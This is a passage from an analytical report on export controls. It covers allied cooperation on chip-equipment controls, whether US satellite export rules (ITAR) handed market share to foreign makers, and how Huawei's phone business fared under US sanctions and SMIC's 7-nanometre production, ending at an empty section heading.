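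China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the controls proposed in the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese news report 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The same report says the White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative. ASML's finance chief argues that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), though ASML would have reason to oppose the bill even if this were untrue.

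### Fewer suppliers, weaker agreement

Some features of the chip industry make cooperation easier than it was under COCOM. Only a few allied countries make the most advanced equipment, and almost no chip factory can operate without American tools or design software. ASML would have more trouble defying a US order than European companies had defying the pipeline ban, because its machines contain American parts. Cooperation has also lasted on one important technology, as the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China under three US administrations.

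Lind and Mastanduno think diverging interests outweigh these advantages. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington can impose a larger penalty than it could in 1982, but its allies have more sales to lose and see less danger in selling to China. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress".

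US pressure can sometimes suit an ally because, as Bown notes, blaming Washington may protect its government from Chinese retaliation. But he doubts that democracies will accept imposed controls for long unless their leaders can persuade voters that the controls serve their country's security.

### Trading controls for concessions

Washington has made it harder to keep allied suppliers in line by bargaining with its own controls. When the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales in 2025, it also lifted restrictions on chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such trades compromise the goal of limiting China's military power. The US government has since gained a direct financial interest in some of the chip trade through its share of H200 sales.

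Allies now have a complaint similar to Thatcher's about wheat. Congress may order ASML to stop servicing older machines in China, although Washington has let Nvidia sell AI chips there. American officials could reply that the means of making a product matter more than the product itself, much as the Bucy Report argued in 1976. But a government that expects Washington to trade away a control has less reason to bear the cost of matching it. It is hard to tell how much this has weakened cooperation, because the Dutch were already resisting American pressure before 2025.

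## Whether satellite controls handed the market to foreign makers

A control that allies do not match can cost American companies sales. Many people think US controls on satellites did worse by building up foreign competitors. From 1999 to 2014 the United States treated commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, while European governments let their companies sell similar ones more freely. The Congressional Research Service (2012) told Congress that the US rules had encouraged foreign rivals to take market share from American manufacturers. Critics of the chip controls, including James Lewis, cite the case as a warning.

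Buyers can escape a control if a supplier outside it offers a comparable product, which is called foreign availability. US rules sometimes apply to a foreign product because it contains American parts, and its maker can then replace those parts, which is called design-out. Foreign availability may exist before a control begins, but design-out takes time and money, so a maker will attempt it only if enough customers want the redesigned product.

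### Two failed launches and a law

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American commercial satellites. These satellites were then on the US munitions list, so the State Department controlled their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the strict US rules for weapons and military equipment. President George H. W. Bush moved some of them to the Commerce Department's looser dual-use rules in 1992, and President Clinton moved the rest in March 1996 (Mahon 2008, *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*).

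Chinese rockets failed in 1995 and 1996, destroying a satellite built by Hughes and another by Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, and engineers from the American companies helped the Chinese look for the causes. Much of the technology in a satellite launcher also works in a ballistic missile. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the 1996 failure. Mahon puts the resulting fines at $65 million.

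Congress responded in 1998 with a law that returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999. The law also barred the president from removing them, a restriction that applied to no other dual-use product. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a CSIS commentary, that the offences had mainly concerned rockets, and that the Commerce Department's satellite licences had never covered rocket data.

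### The "ITAR-free" satellite

If a French satellite contained even one American component from the munitions list, its maker needed US permission to send it to another country, and the US did not give permission for China. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a foreign product normally needs no US licence to go abroad if controlled American content makes up less than 25 per cent of its value. The U.S. Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) says that uncertainty over licences encouraged other countries to develop satellites without American suppliers.

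The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one, APStar 6, in April 2005. An American diplomatic cable from 2008, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, lists APStar 6 with two other satellites that the company built for China, ChinaSat 6B and ChinaSat 9. All three used a version of the company's Spacebus 4000 design.

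The Defense and State departments recommended looser rules in 2012, and Congress restored the president's power to change them. The U.S. Department of State (2014) then rewrote the satellite section of the munitions list to describe more precisely which items it covered. Most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014.

The change did not help China, because the 25 per cent allowance does not apply to countries under a US arms embargo. If a European satellite bound for China contains even one American connector designed for satellites, the exporter needs a US licence, which the US government refuses by default.

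### The figures behind the usual claim

The most quoted figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which drew on a Commerce Department survey of 202 space companies and business units. The assessment reports that the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. The companies said ITAR licensing cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue but about 17 per cent of its foreign sales.

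The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, an essay from January 2006, gives a steeper fall, from 83 to 50 per cent. The difference arises largely from which satellites each source counts. The laboratory's own figures vary almost as much:

| US share of | Before the law | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
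| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched to geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The 83 per cent in The Space Review is close to the 84 per cent in the table's middle row. That row includes the dozens of small satellites that American companies built in the late 1990s for low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, so the US share was bound to fall once those networks were complete. The bottom row covers only the large satellites that relay television and telephone signals from a fixed point above the equator. European and American makers competed to sell these satellites, and in this row the US share fell by ten points.

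The largest estimate of the damage comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers. It claimed that they lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, and about 9,000 jobs a year, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The revenue loss averages $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss companies reported in the 2007 survey.

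A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If American makers had kept their 63 per cent share of revenue from 1999 to 2006, they would have earned about $14 billion more, or $1.8 billion a year. The export rules could account for a loss as large as the association's only if they caused practically the whole decline.

The survey figures have the opposite problem. They leave out business that companies never tried to win. They also depend on guesses about which sales would otherwise have been made, from companies that wanted looser rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeated the survey with a much larger group and estimated lost sales of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009–12. Most of the companies that reported losses put theirs below $2 million.

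The State Department caused most of these losses by approving applications slowly rather than by refusing them. It turned down only about 1 per cent of the surveyed companies' ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. But an American company needed an approved agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 to 106 days.

### Did the American share recover?

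Hoffner argues that the story of the ITAR-free satellite is mostly a myth. One objection to studies that blame ITAR is that their market figures tend to stop before 2009, when the US share was already recovering. That share reached 69 per cent in 2013, higher than before the 1998 law, even though satellites were still on the munitions list.

The 69 per cent is correct, but it reveals little about exports. According to the Satellite Industry Association's *SIA 2014 State of the Satellite Industry Report Reveals Continued Industry Growth* (2014), American revenue jumped from $8.2 billion to $10.9 billion that year because manufacturers delivered many expensive satellites to the US government, which does not need an export licence to buy them. Government demand also drove the rise in 2009, according to Satellite News' *SIA Report* (2010).

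According to the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015), American makers earned $10 billion in 2014, 75 per cent of it from US government contracts, while foreign makers earned $5.9 billion. Excluding those contracts leaves American makers with $2.5 billion and reduces the US share from 63 per cent to about 30. The lower figure understates the US share, because the foreign total still includes satellites that other governments bought from their own companies.

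Orders for commercial geostationary satellites are a fairer test. By the association's count, American makers won 94 of the 169 orders between 2008 and 2014, or 56 per cent. The International Trade Administration (2011) similarly said they regularly held about half of the commercial market. They had not regained their 72 per cent share of the mid-1990s, but they still won most of the orders under the strict rules.

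Easing the rules made no obvious difference to American makers' share of orders. In 2015 they won 11 of 17 orders for commercial communications satellites, or 65 per cent, according to Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*. Their share of geostationary orders in 2013 was the same. With so few orders, though, each one shifts the 2015 share by about six percentage points.

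### Matching sales to the rules at the time of the order

Hoffner also objects that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, not the year of the order. He puts the gap at three years or more, while The Space Review puts it at 20 to 30 months. A satellite launched in 2000 is therefore weak evidence of how buyers reacted to a law that took effect in 1999. The laboratory allowed for this by treating 1999–2001 as a transition period, but most people who quote its figures compare only the first and last periods.

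Its yearly revenue figures can be regrouped by the rules that applied when customers probably placed their orders:

| Rules at the time of the order | US share of revenue, assuming a two-year gap | US share of revenue, assuming a three-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed rules, before 1996 | 62% | 63% |
| Commerce Department rules, 1996–98 | 60% | 52% |
| Munitions rules, from 1999 | 41% | 42% |

With a gap of two years, the data fit the usual claim, because the US share hardly changes under the Commerce Department's rules and drops by 19 percentage points after the law. With a gap of three years, about half of the fall comes when the rules were at their loosest, so something other than ITAR must have caused that half. The two results differ because of 2001, when the US share was only about 40 per cent. Buyers might have ordered that year's satellites just before the law or just after it.

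A three-year gap also means that the 63 per cent came from satellites ordered before Clinton relaxed the rules. Bush had already moved some satellites to the Commerce Department in 1992, so Hoffner is only partly right that customers bought many of these under ITAR.

With a three-year gap, the shares for geostationary satellites were 72 per cent before the relaxation, 66 per cent during it and 62 per cent after the 1998 law. The share fell by six points when the rules were loosened and by another four when they were tightened, which looks more like a slow decline than a response to the law.

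The shares also give a rough estimate of lost sales. Customers ordered about 24 commercial geostationary satellites a year between 2008 and 2014, and The Space Review puts the average cost of one at $200 million to $500 million. Four points of market share therefore equal about one satellite a year, or $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion, and the full ten points equal between two and three satellites, or $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The losses that companies reported in the 2007 survey, about $590 million a year for all space products, fit this range much better than the industry association's $1.9 billion.

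### The telecom bust and European ambitions

Hoffner also attributes the shift partly to the collapse of telecommunications companies after 2000. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled plans for a large network. The collapse removed customers for American satellites, but it doesn't explain the whole shift to foreign makers. American makers' average yearly revenue was about a third lower in 2001–03 than in 1996–2000, while foreign makers' was about 40 per cent higher. The average yearly total fell by only 5 per cent.

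This explanation is also hard to reconcile with Hoffner's point about delayed revenue. If revenue follows orders by three years, a slump in orders in 2001 would have reduced revenue in 2004, but the US share had reached about 40 per cent well before then.

Hoffner thinks foreign competition was inevitable because Europe and China wanted space industries for security and jobs. There is good evidence for this in Europe. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new basic satellite designs between 2002 and 2006, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. The Space Review, which blames ITAR for much of the decline, concedes that France partly owned Alcatel and that many satellite operators are partly owned by governments with their own diplomatic aims.

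Still, some customers did leave because of the rules. The Space Review reports that Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also went to Astrium after tiring of the approval process. In the seven years after the change, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to US export rules and instead placed more than six orders with European and Israeli makers, costing the United States an estimated $1.5 billion to $3 billion. The lost Chinese orders differ from the others because Congress intended to stop sales to China, but not to customers such as Telesat Canada.

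### American parts in the ITAR-free satellite

Hoffner's most damaging point is that the "ITAR-free" satellites contained American parts from the munitions list. The State Department began investigating in 2008, according to the trade publication SpaceNews. In August 2013, after abandoning the product line, Thales Alenia Space admitted that the parts had been there all along. The company said in a statement printed by SpaceNews that American suppliers had wrongly classified them as commercial or dual-use since about 2000.

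Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, was one of the suppliers. Between 2001 and 2003, it shipped to France 100 radiation-resistant chips customised for the Spacebus 4000. It agreed to an $8 million fine, half of which the government suspended (SpaceNews).

The case weakens the claim that ITAR led Europeans to stop using American parts. Europe's leading satellite maker had not removed them all, despite a strong commercial reason to do so. But the case does not prove that the rules were harmless to American companies, since customers who believed the "ITAR-free" label could choose a European satellite because of it. Hoffner also notes that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014, but the State Department's investigation may have ended the supply while customers still wanted them.

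The timing is a bigger problem for the usual claim that the controls handed the market to foreign makers. No ITAR-free satellite contributed to launch revenue until 2005, and the US share had fallen by then. Alcatel's share doubled from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, so it must have grown largely by selling satellites that were not ITAR-free. Some of its customers may have wanted to avoid American licensing, but designing out American parts had not yet contributed much to the shift in market share.

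Design-out probably did more harm to American makers of parts. Market shares for complete satellites don't measure this harm, because a French satellite counts as French whether its sensors are American or French. The European Space Agency reportedly had a star tracker redesigned to use French components instead of American ones. Star trackers use the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. In the 2014 survey, 257 organisations said that export controls had led foreign customers to design out or avoid American space products. One complained that European competitors had used the opportunity to develop similar products, which they then sold in the United States as well.

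The rules also burdened small suppliers more. In 2006, complying with export controls cost the largest group of companies about 1 per cent of their foreign sales, but it cost makers of simpler parts and materials nearly 8 per cent.

### Did the controls slow China's space industry?

Congress passed the law because of China's rockets, but most of the later debate was about American sales. Even a large loss of sales might have been worth accepting if the controls had held back Chinese missiles. Hoffner suggests further research on how the controls affected the pace of Chinese development, but nobody seems to have measured this.

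Despite the controls, Chinese operators could buy communications satellites in Europe and Israel, and China also built its own. The China Academy of Space Technology developed a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and had sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela by 2006. The Space Review says the DFH-4 appealed to countries worried about US export policy. The Defense and State departments concluded in 2012 that strict controls "will not stop development of foreign, and possibly adversarial, space assets".

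But a country can make progress and still move more slowly than it would have with American help. The State Department claimed that Aeroflex's chips had given China "a more reliable satellite capability", which implies that blocking them would have done some good. The department made that claim in a document accusing Aeroflex of breaking the law, so it had reason to stress the harm. The satellites were also finished French products, so Chinese engineers may have learned little from the chips about building their own.

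The controls probably affected China's launch business more. Chinese rockets had made seven of the 21 launches for Iridium's first network in the late 1990s. After 1999 they could not legally launch a satellite with American munitions-list parts, which ruled out most Western customers. When Thales Alenia Space dropped its ITAR-free line, it could no longer offer customers a Chinese launch. China lost revenue and some experience when it lost foreign customers, but its government had its own satellites to launch, so its rocket engineers still had work.

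American advice may have mattered more to China than satellites or launch contracts. The Defense and State departments thought a country gained more from talking to foreign engineers about a problem it could not solve than from taking apart a foreign product. They therefore wanted to keep advice on launches and failures under munitions rules, even as they proposed releasing ordinary satellites from them. The help that followed the 1996 failure is a plausible example of what concerned them. If the controls slowed China, it was most likely by preventing more help of this kind, but how much time China lost is unknown.

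### Which lessons apply to AI chips

Arabsat and Telesat left because they could not be sure of getting their satellites on time, though they had no particular reason to expect a refusal from Washington. Buyers of AI chips also worry about late delivery, since a data centre without chips earns nothing. Washington reversed its ban on the H20 after three months, and since 19 November 2026 the remote access rule has required licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Slow or unpredictable licensing could push buyers in those countries towards other suppliers, even if officials approve nearly every application.

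Domestic demand protects American companies in both industries. The US government kept satellite makers in business while they lost foreign orders. Nvidia's largest customers are American technology companies, which do not need an export licence to install its chips in data centres at home.

The main difference is that satellites had more rival suppliers than AI chips do. When Congress changed the satellite rules in 1999, Europe already had experienced makers of complete satellites, and their governments were willing to let them sell to China. No company in Europe, Japan or South Korea sells an AI chip comparable to Nvidia's on a large scale. The most likely substitutes come from China itself, and Huawei would have to make them in far greater numbers than satellites are made. Customers worldwide ordered only 21 commercial geostationary satellites in 2014, while a single AI developer may want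 hundreds of thousands of chips.

Foreign companies would also find it harder to design American technology out of AI chips than out of satellites. Thales Alenia Space had to find substitutes for American components, many of which other companies could make, and it still failed to replace them all. Because the foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American parts, a foreign company that wanted an AI chip free of US controls would need a different factory as well as a different design.

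## Huawei's phone business under US sanctions

In 2020 the United States barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's phone chips, from supplying it, and Huawei has since had to find a factory beyond the reach of US controls. Huawei lost most of its phone business, came back in 2023 with a processor made in China, and by late 2026 was selling more phones in China than any other company.

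The case is a good test of a chokepoint, a step in production that only a few firms can perform. In 2020 only TSMC and Samsung could mass-produce 5-nanometre chips, the most advanced of the time. Both relied on American equipment, which gave Washington leverage over them. A chokepoint fails if the buyer finds a supplier that Washington can't influence, or a way to do without the step.

### What the 2019 listing cut off

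On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, including HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips. Exporters then needed a licence to supply them with anything subject to US export rules, and officials would normally refuse. BIS justified the listing in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) by citing an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran, so the campaign against the company's phones began partly as punishment.

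The listing stopped most sales of American chips and software to Huawei. Huawei could still use the basic code of Android, Google's phone operating system, because anyone may download it. But Google could no longer license its app store, maps and email for new Huawei models. This mattered little in China, where Google's services were already unavailable. In Europe, where Huawei was selling about a quarter of all phones, losing them made new models much less attractive.

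A temporary licence, which BIS renewed until August 2020, let companies keep supporting Huawei networks and phones already in use, including some in rural America. More importantly, Huawei could still buy from foreign factories. TSMC needed no licence to supply its phone chips because they contained less than 25 per cent controlled American content and were not made directly from the kinds of American technology that the rules then covered.

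### One chip under the foreign direct product rule

The Kirin 9000, the processor in Huawei's best phone of 2020, reached its buyer in four steps:

1. HiSilicon's engineers in China designed the circuit with American software.
2. They sent the design to TSMC in Taiwan.
3. TSMC made the chip with equipment that included American machines.
4. TSMC shipped the chip to Huawei.

In May 2020 BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, even if no American company sold them and they contained no American parts. In an example in the notice (Federal Register 2020), a foreign factory needs a US licence to ship Huawei a chip that Huawei designed if the factory's essential equipment, including testing equipment, comes from listed American technology. TSMC could use the same machines to make chips for Apple without a licence under this rule, because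 the rule depended on who had designed the chip and who would receive it.

The May rule left a gap, because Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap three months later with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which applied the control whenever Huawei was a party to the deal or the item would go into a Huawei product. According to *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, this captured a wide range of off-the-shelf products.

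| Chip that Huawei wants to buy | After May 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Huawei's design, made by TSMC | Free | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| MediaTek's design, made by TSMC | Free | Free | Licence needed |

TSMC complied with the US sanctions because it needed American machines, spare parts and customers far more than it needed Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. Other customers soon took over the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue kept growing.

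### The collapse

The table combines market researchers' estimates of phone shipments with revenue from Huawei's annual reports.

| Year | Phones shipped (millions) | Share of world market | Company revenue (billion yuan) | Revenue from consumer devices (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 206 | 15% | 721 | 349 |
| 2019 | 241 | 18% | 859 | 467 |
| 2020 | 189 | 15% | 891 | 483 |
| 2021 | about 35 | about 3% | 637 | 243 |

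Huawei's phone business kept growing after the 2019 listing and collapsed only after the United States cut off its supply of chips from TSMC. Its sales abroad stayed at about 100 million phones in 2019, while sales in China rose from about 105 million to 141 million, helped by patriotic buyers. In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei overtook Samsung as the world's largest phone maker.

Huawei's stockpiles reduced the early effect of the sanctions. Its inventories grew by 73 per cent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, and BIS let TSMC deliver chips until 14 September 2020 if production had begun before the May rule. These reserves lasted about two years. By the third quarter of 2022, HiSilicon's share of the world's phone processors had fallen to zero, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. Huawei meanwhile used chips from the American company Qualcomm under licence, but the US government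 allowed only versions without 5G.

Some of the drop in shipments came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper brand, in November 2020 to a group of dealers and companies backed by the city of Shenzhen. Honor had been shipping about 70 million phones a year. Excluding Honor, Huawei's shipments fell from roughly 119 million phones in 2020 to 35 million, a drop of about 70 per cent rather than the 81 per cent that the table's figures give. The sale was still a result of the sanctions, because Huawei sold Honor when it could not get parts for it. But Honor was not on the Entity List, so it could again buy American chips and license Google's apps, and China kept the engineers and phone business that Huawei had lost.

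### A 7-nanometre chip from older machines

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro without advance notice. China's SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, with a 7-nanometre-class process called N+2. ("7-nanometre" is a trade name for a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them.) heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reputedly a close copy of TSMC's first 7-nanometre process.

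SMIC had no EUV machines and used older DUV ones. A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, but the densest layers of such a chip need lines about half as far apart. One solution is to expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time so that new lines fall between the old ones. Another, which chipmakers use for the finest lines, multiplies a single printed pattern:

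1. Print a row of ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. Coat them with a thin film, then etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges.
3. Remove the ridges. Each leaves two thin walls, so the walls are 64 nanometres apart.
4. Treat the walls as new ridges and repeat, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.

The dimensions in this example come from SMIC's newer N+3 process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) reconstructed the process by cutting open a Huawei chip and examining it under an electron microscope. The chipmaker then needs further exposures to cut the long lines into a working circuit.

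Every extra operation takes time on expensive machines and adds a chance of error, especially of placing one pattern slightly out of line with another. If each operation spoils a fraction *f* of the chips, the share that survives *k* extra operations is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose 80 per cent of the chips made in a factory with EUV machines work, and a factory without them needs 20 extra operations that each spoil 2 per cent of the chips. About two thirds of the chips survive the extra operations, so the yield drops from 80 to about 53 per cent. If the extra operations also raise the cost of each wafer by 30 per cent, a working chip costs almost twice as much.

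These numbers are invented, and SMIC does not publish its real yields. Tom's Hardware quoted an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights who expected "significant yield challenges" with N+3 because its wires are so close together.

An expensive phone can absorb this kind of cost. If a processor costs $100 instead of $50, that adds about 3 per cent to the price of a $1,500 phone. Phone processors are also much smaller than AI chips. Huawei's Kirin 9030 covers about 140 square millimetres, compared with 814 for Nvidia's H20. If flaws are scattered randomly and 70 per cent of chips work at the smaller size, only about 13 per cent would work at the larger one, not counting chips rescued by switching off faulty parts. The Mate 60 Pro was therefore weak evidence that China could make AI chips cheaply.

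### Why the chokepoint failed at 7 nanometres

SMIC also uses American machines, and the foreign direct product rule covers factories in China as well as Taiwan, so SMIC would need a US licence to make Huawei's processors. But Washington had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, so it had less left to threaten SMIC with than it had with TSMC, which could lose a great deal by disobeying. SMIC had already lost much of its access to American technology, and it gained a huge customer in Huawei.

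The order of the controls also helped SMIC. The United States stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020 but did not broadly restrict advanced chipmaking tools until October 2022. In between, SMIC could still buy much of the equipment it needed to replace TSMC as Huawei's supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC reached its N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

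Huawei still obtained some foreign parts. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in a Huawei phone from late 2025. Samsung has mass-produced that type of memory only since 2022, so it could not have come from stock that Huawei built up before the 2020 rules. Samsung makes memory with American equipment, so a sale to Huawei should have required a licence. It is unclear how Huawei obtained the memory. Another version of the phone had memory from the Chinese company CXMT, which suggests that Huawei was also developing a domestic source.

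### Later processors

The Kirin 9030 of November 2025 was the first Huawei processor made with SMIC's N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. SMIC matched that density without EUV by using finer and more difficult patterning.

In their comparison, the Kirin 9030 Pro, despite its density, performed like the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core did 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. Part of this gap comes from SMIC's manufacturing process, and the rest comes from Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old.

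The Kirin 9050 Pro, announced in September 2026, takes a different approach, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. It splits a circuit between two layers of silicon bonded face to face. Signals travel shorter distances, so the chip can run faster without smaller transistors. Huawei claims its top phones are 31 per cent faster than the previous generation, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* calls the results impressive.

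Stacking uses more silicon wafers per phone, and Huawei is short of chipmaking capacity. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said in September that advanced chip capacity "remains very limited in China" and that Huawei's AI chips draw on the same supply. This may be why only the most expensive Mate 90 models have the new processor. The standard model uses the previous year's Kirin 9030 (Chu 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*).

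Huawei expects that stacking layers of transistors will let its chips reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, matching the most advanced foreign processes. Ahmad and Wagner object that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers but the area of only one. By that method, a 2026 AMD chip already has about 460 million per square millimetre.

Huawei also said that its new processor contained no American components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Having no American components would not by itself exempt the processor from the foreign direct product rule.

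### Survival, rank and distance from the frontier

Huawei's survival was never much in doubt. It stayed profitable every year, partly because of the sale of Honor and its large network equipment business. Its revenue recovered from 637 billion yuan in 2021 to 862 billion in 2024 and about 880 billion in 2025, just below the 2020 peak. But its consumer business brought in 339 billion yuan in 2024, 30 per cent less than in 2020. Other products, such as network equipment, cloud services and systems for cars, made up much of the difference.

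Huawei's rank depends on the market. In China it ranked first in the third quarter of 2026, shipping 12.2 million phones for 21.1 per cent of the market, ahead of Apple with 17.8 per cent (金融界's *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026)). IDC, the research firm behind these figures, reports in *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) that Huawei's shipments grew by 17.3 per cent from a year earlier while the whole market shrank by 15.4 per cent. Lower prices probably helped. AsiaOne reports that the average price of a Huawei phone fell by 14.7 per cent over the year to the second quarter, while the average price of a phone in China rose by 11.3 per cent.

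In 2019 Huawei and Honor together sold an average of 35 million phones a quarter in China, almost three times as many as it now takes to rank first there.

Huawei's phone business never recovered abroad. The company developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which used Android code until 2024. The current version supports more than 450,000 apps and services. That is enough for China, where buyers rely on Chinese apps, but customers elsewhere still expect Google's. World shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were probably about 255 million phones, so Huawei's sales in China were about 5 per cent of the world market. Huawei and Honor together had 18 per cent in 2019.

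Huawei's phone chips have fallen behind the frontier since 2020, when the company was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The Mate 60 Pro, which marked Huawei's return, used a 7-nanometre-class chip, made with a less advanced process than the chip in its 2020 phone. Huawei had released its first phone with a 7-nanometre chip, made by TSMC, five years before the Mate 60 Pro.

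The lag has since lengthened. If it had stayed at five years, SMIC would have matched TSMC's 5-nanometre process by late 2025. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found SMIC's N+3 process significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, and TSMC was by then starting mass production at 2 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 5-nanometre density without EUV, but expect each step to take longer and cost more than the last.

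### What listing does to other Chinese companies

Huawei is too large and too important to Beijing to be typical. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the effects on Entity List companies more generally. The economists work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. They found 1,227 Chinese entries on the list and had enough financial data from 2012 to 2024 to study 149 of them.

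Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares each listed company's change since the year before its listing with the change at similar companies that were not listed, or not yet. If a listed company's revenue falls from 100 to 80 while revenue at similar companies rises from 100 to 130, the estimated effect is a loss of 38 per cent, because 80 is 38 per cent less than 130. Their average results over five years were:

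| Measure | Effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | no significant effect |
| Solvency (ability to cover debts) | no significant effect |

Companies' revenue was 35 per cent lower one year after listing and 82 per cent lower after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks companies but does not, on average, drive them out of business.

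The second half of that conclusion is weak. A company needed at least three years of data after its listing to enter the sample, which excluded any that quickly went bankrupt. The size of the revenue loss is also uncertain. Albertson and colleagues worked with logarithms, and if the 58 per cent is a logarithmic difference of 0.58, the actual fall was 44 per cent. They also could not see whether listed companies had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, the companies lost less than the figures suggest.

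Even so, the direction of the result is credible, since listed and unlisted companies had followed similar trends before the listings. Huawei, too, is better judged against how it might have grown without sanctions than against its past revenue. Its revenue in 2024 was almost the same as in 2019, but it had been growing by almost 20 per cent a year before the sanctions took hold. If growth had slowed to 8 per cent a year, revenue would have reached about 1,260 billion yuan by 2024. The actual figure was about a third lower.

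The average listed company in the study had revenue of about 700 million yuan before its listing, less than a thousandth of Huawei's. Few such companies could have stockpiled chips for two years or persuaded SMIC to reserve its best production lines for them. Huawei also faced tighter rules than most, because the expanded foreign direct product rule does not apply to companies with an ordinary listing.

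### State help and home demand

Direct subsidies explain little of the recovery. Huawei recorded about 6.5 billion yuan in government grants in 2022, around 1 per cent of its revenue. State help for its suppliers and for the buyers of its Honor phone brand mattered more. SMIC's state shareholders could tolerate costly production that private investors might have refused to fund. Companies backed by the Shenzhen government helped buy Honor when Huawei needed cash. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong. This would make it harder for Washington to stop production by acting against SMIC alone.

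Home demand was at least as important. China is the world's largest phone market, and its buyers did not need Google's services. Many chose Huawei out of patriotism, and from 2023 some government offices told staff not to bring iPhones to work. These customers paid premium prices for Huawei phones with slower processors. The Soviet computer industry also had a home market, but its customers had little choice and little influence over quality. Huawei still had to compete with Apple and with Chinese rivals that could buy the best foreign chips.

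### Failure or success

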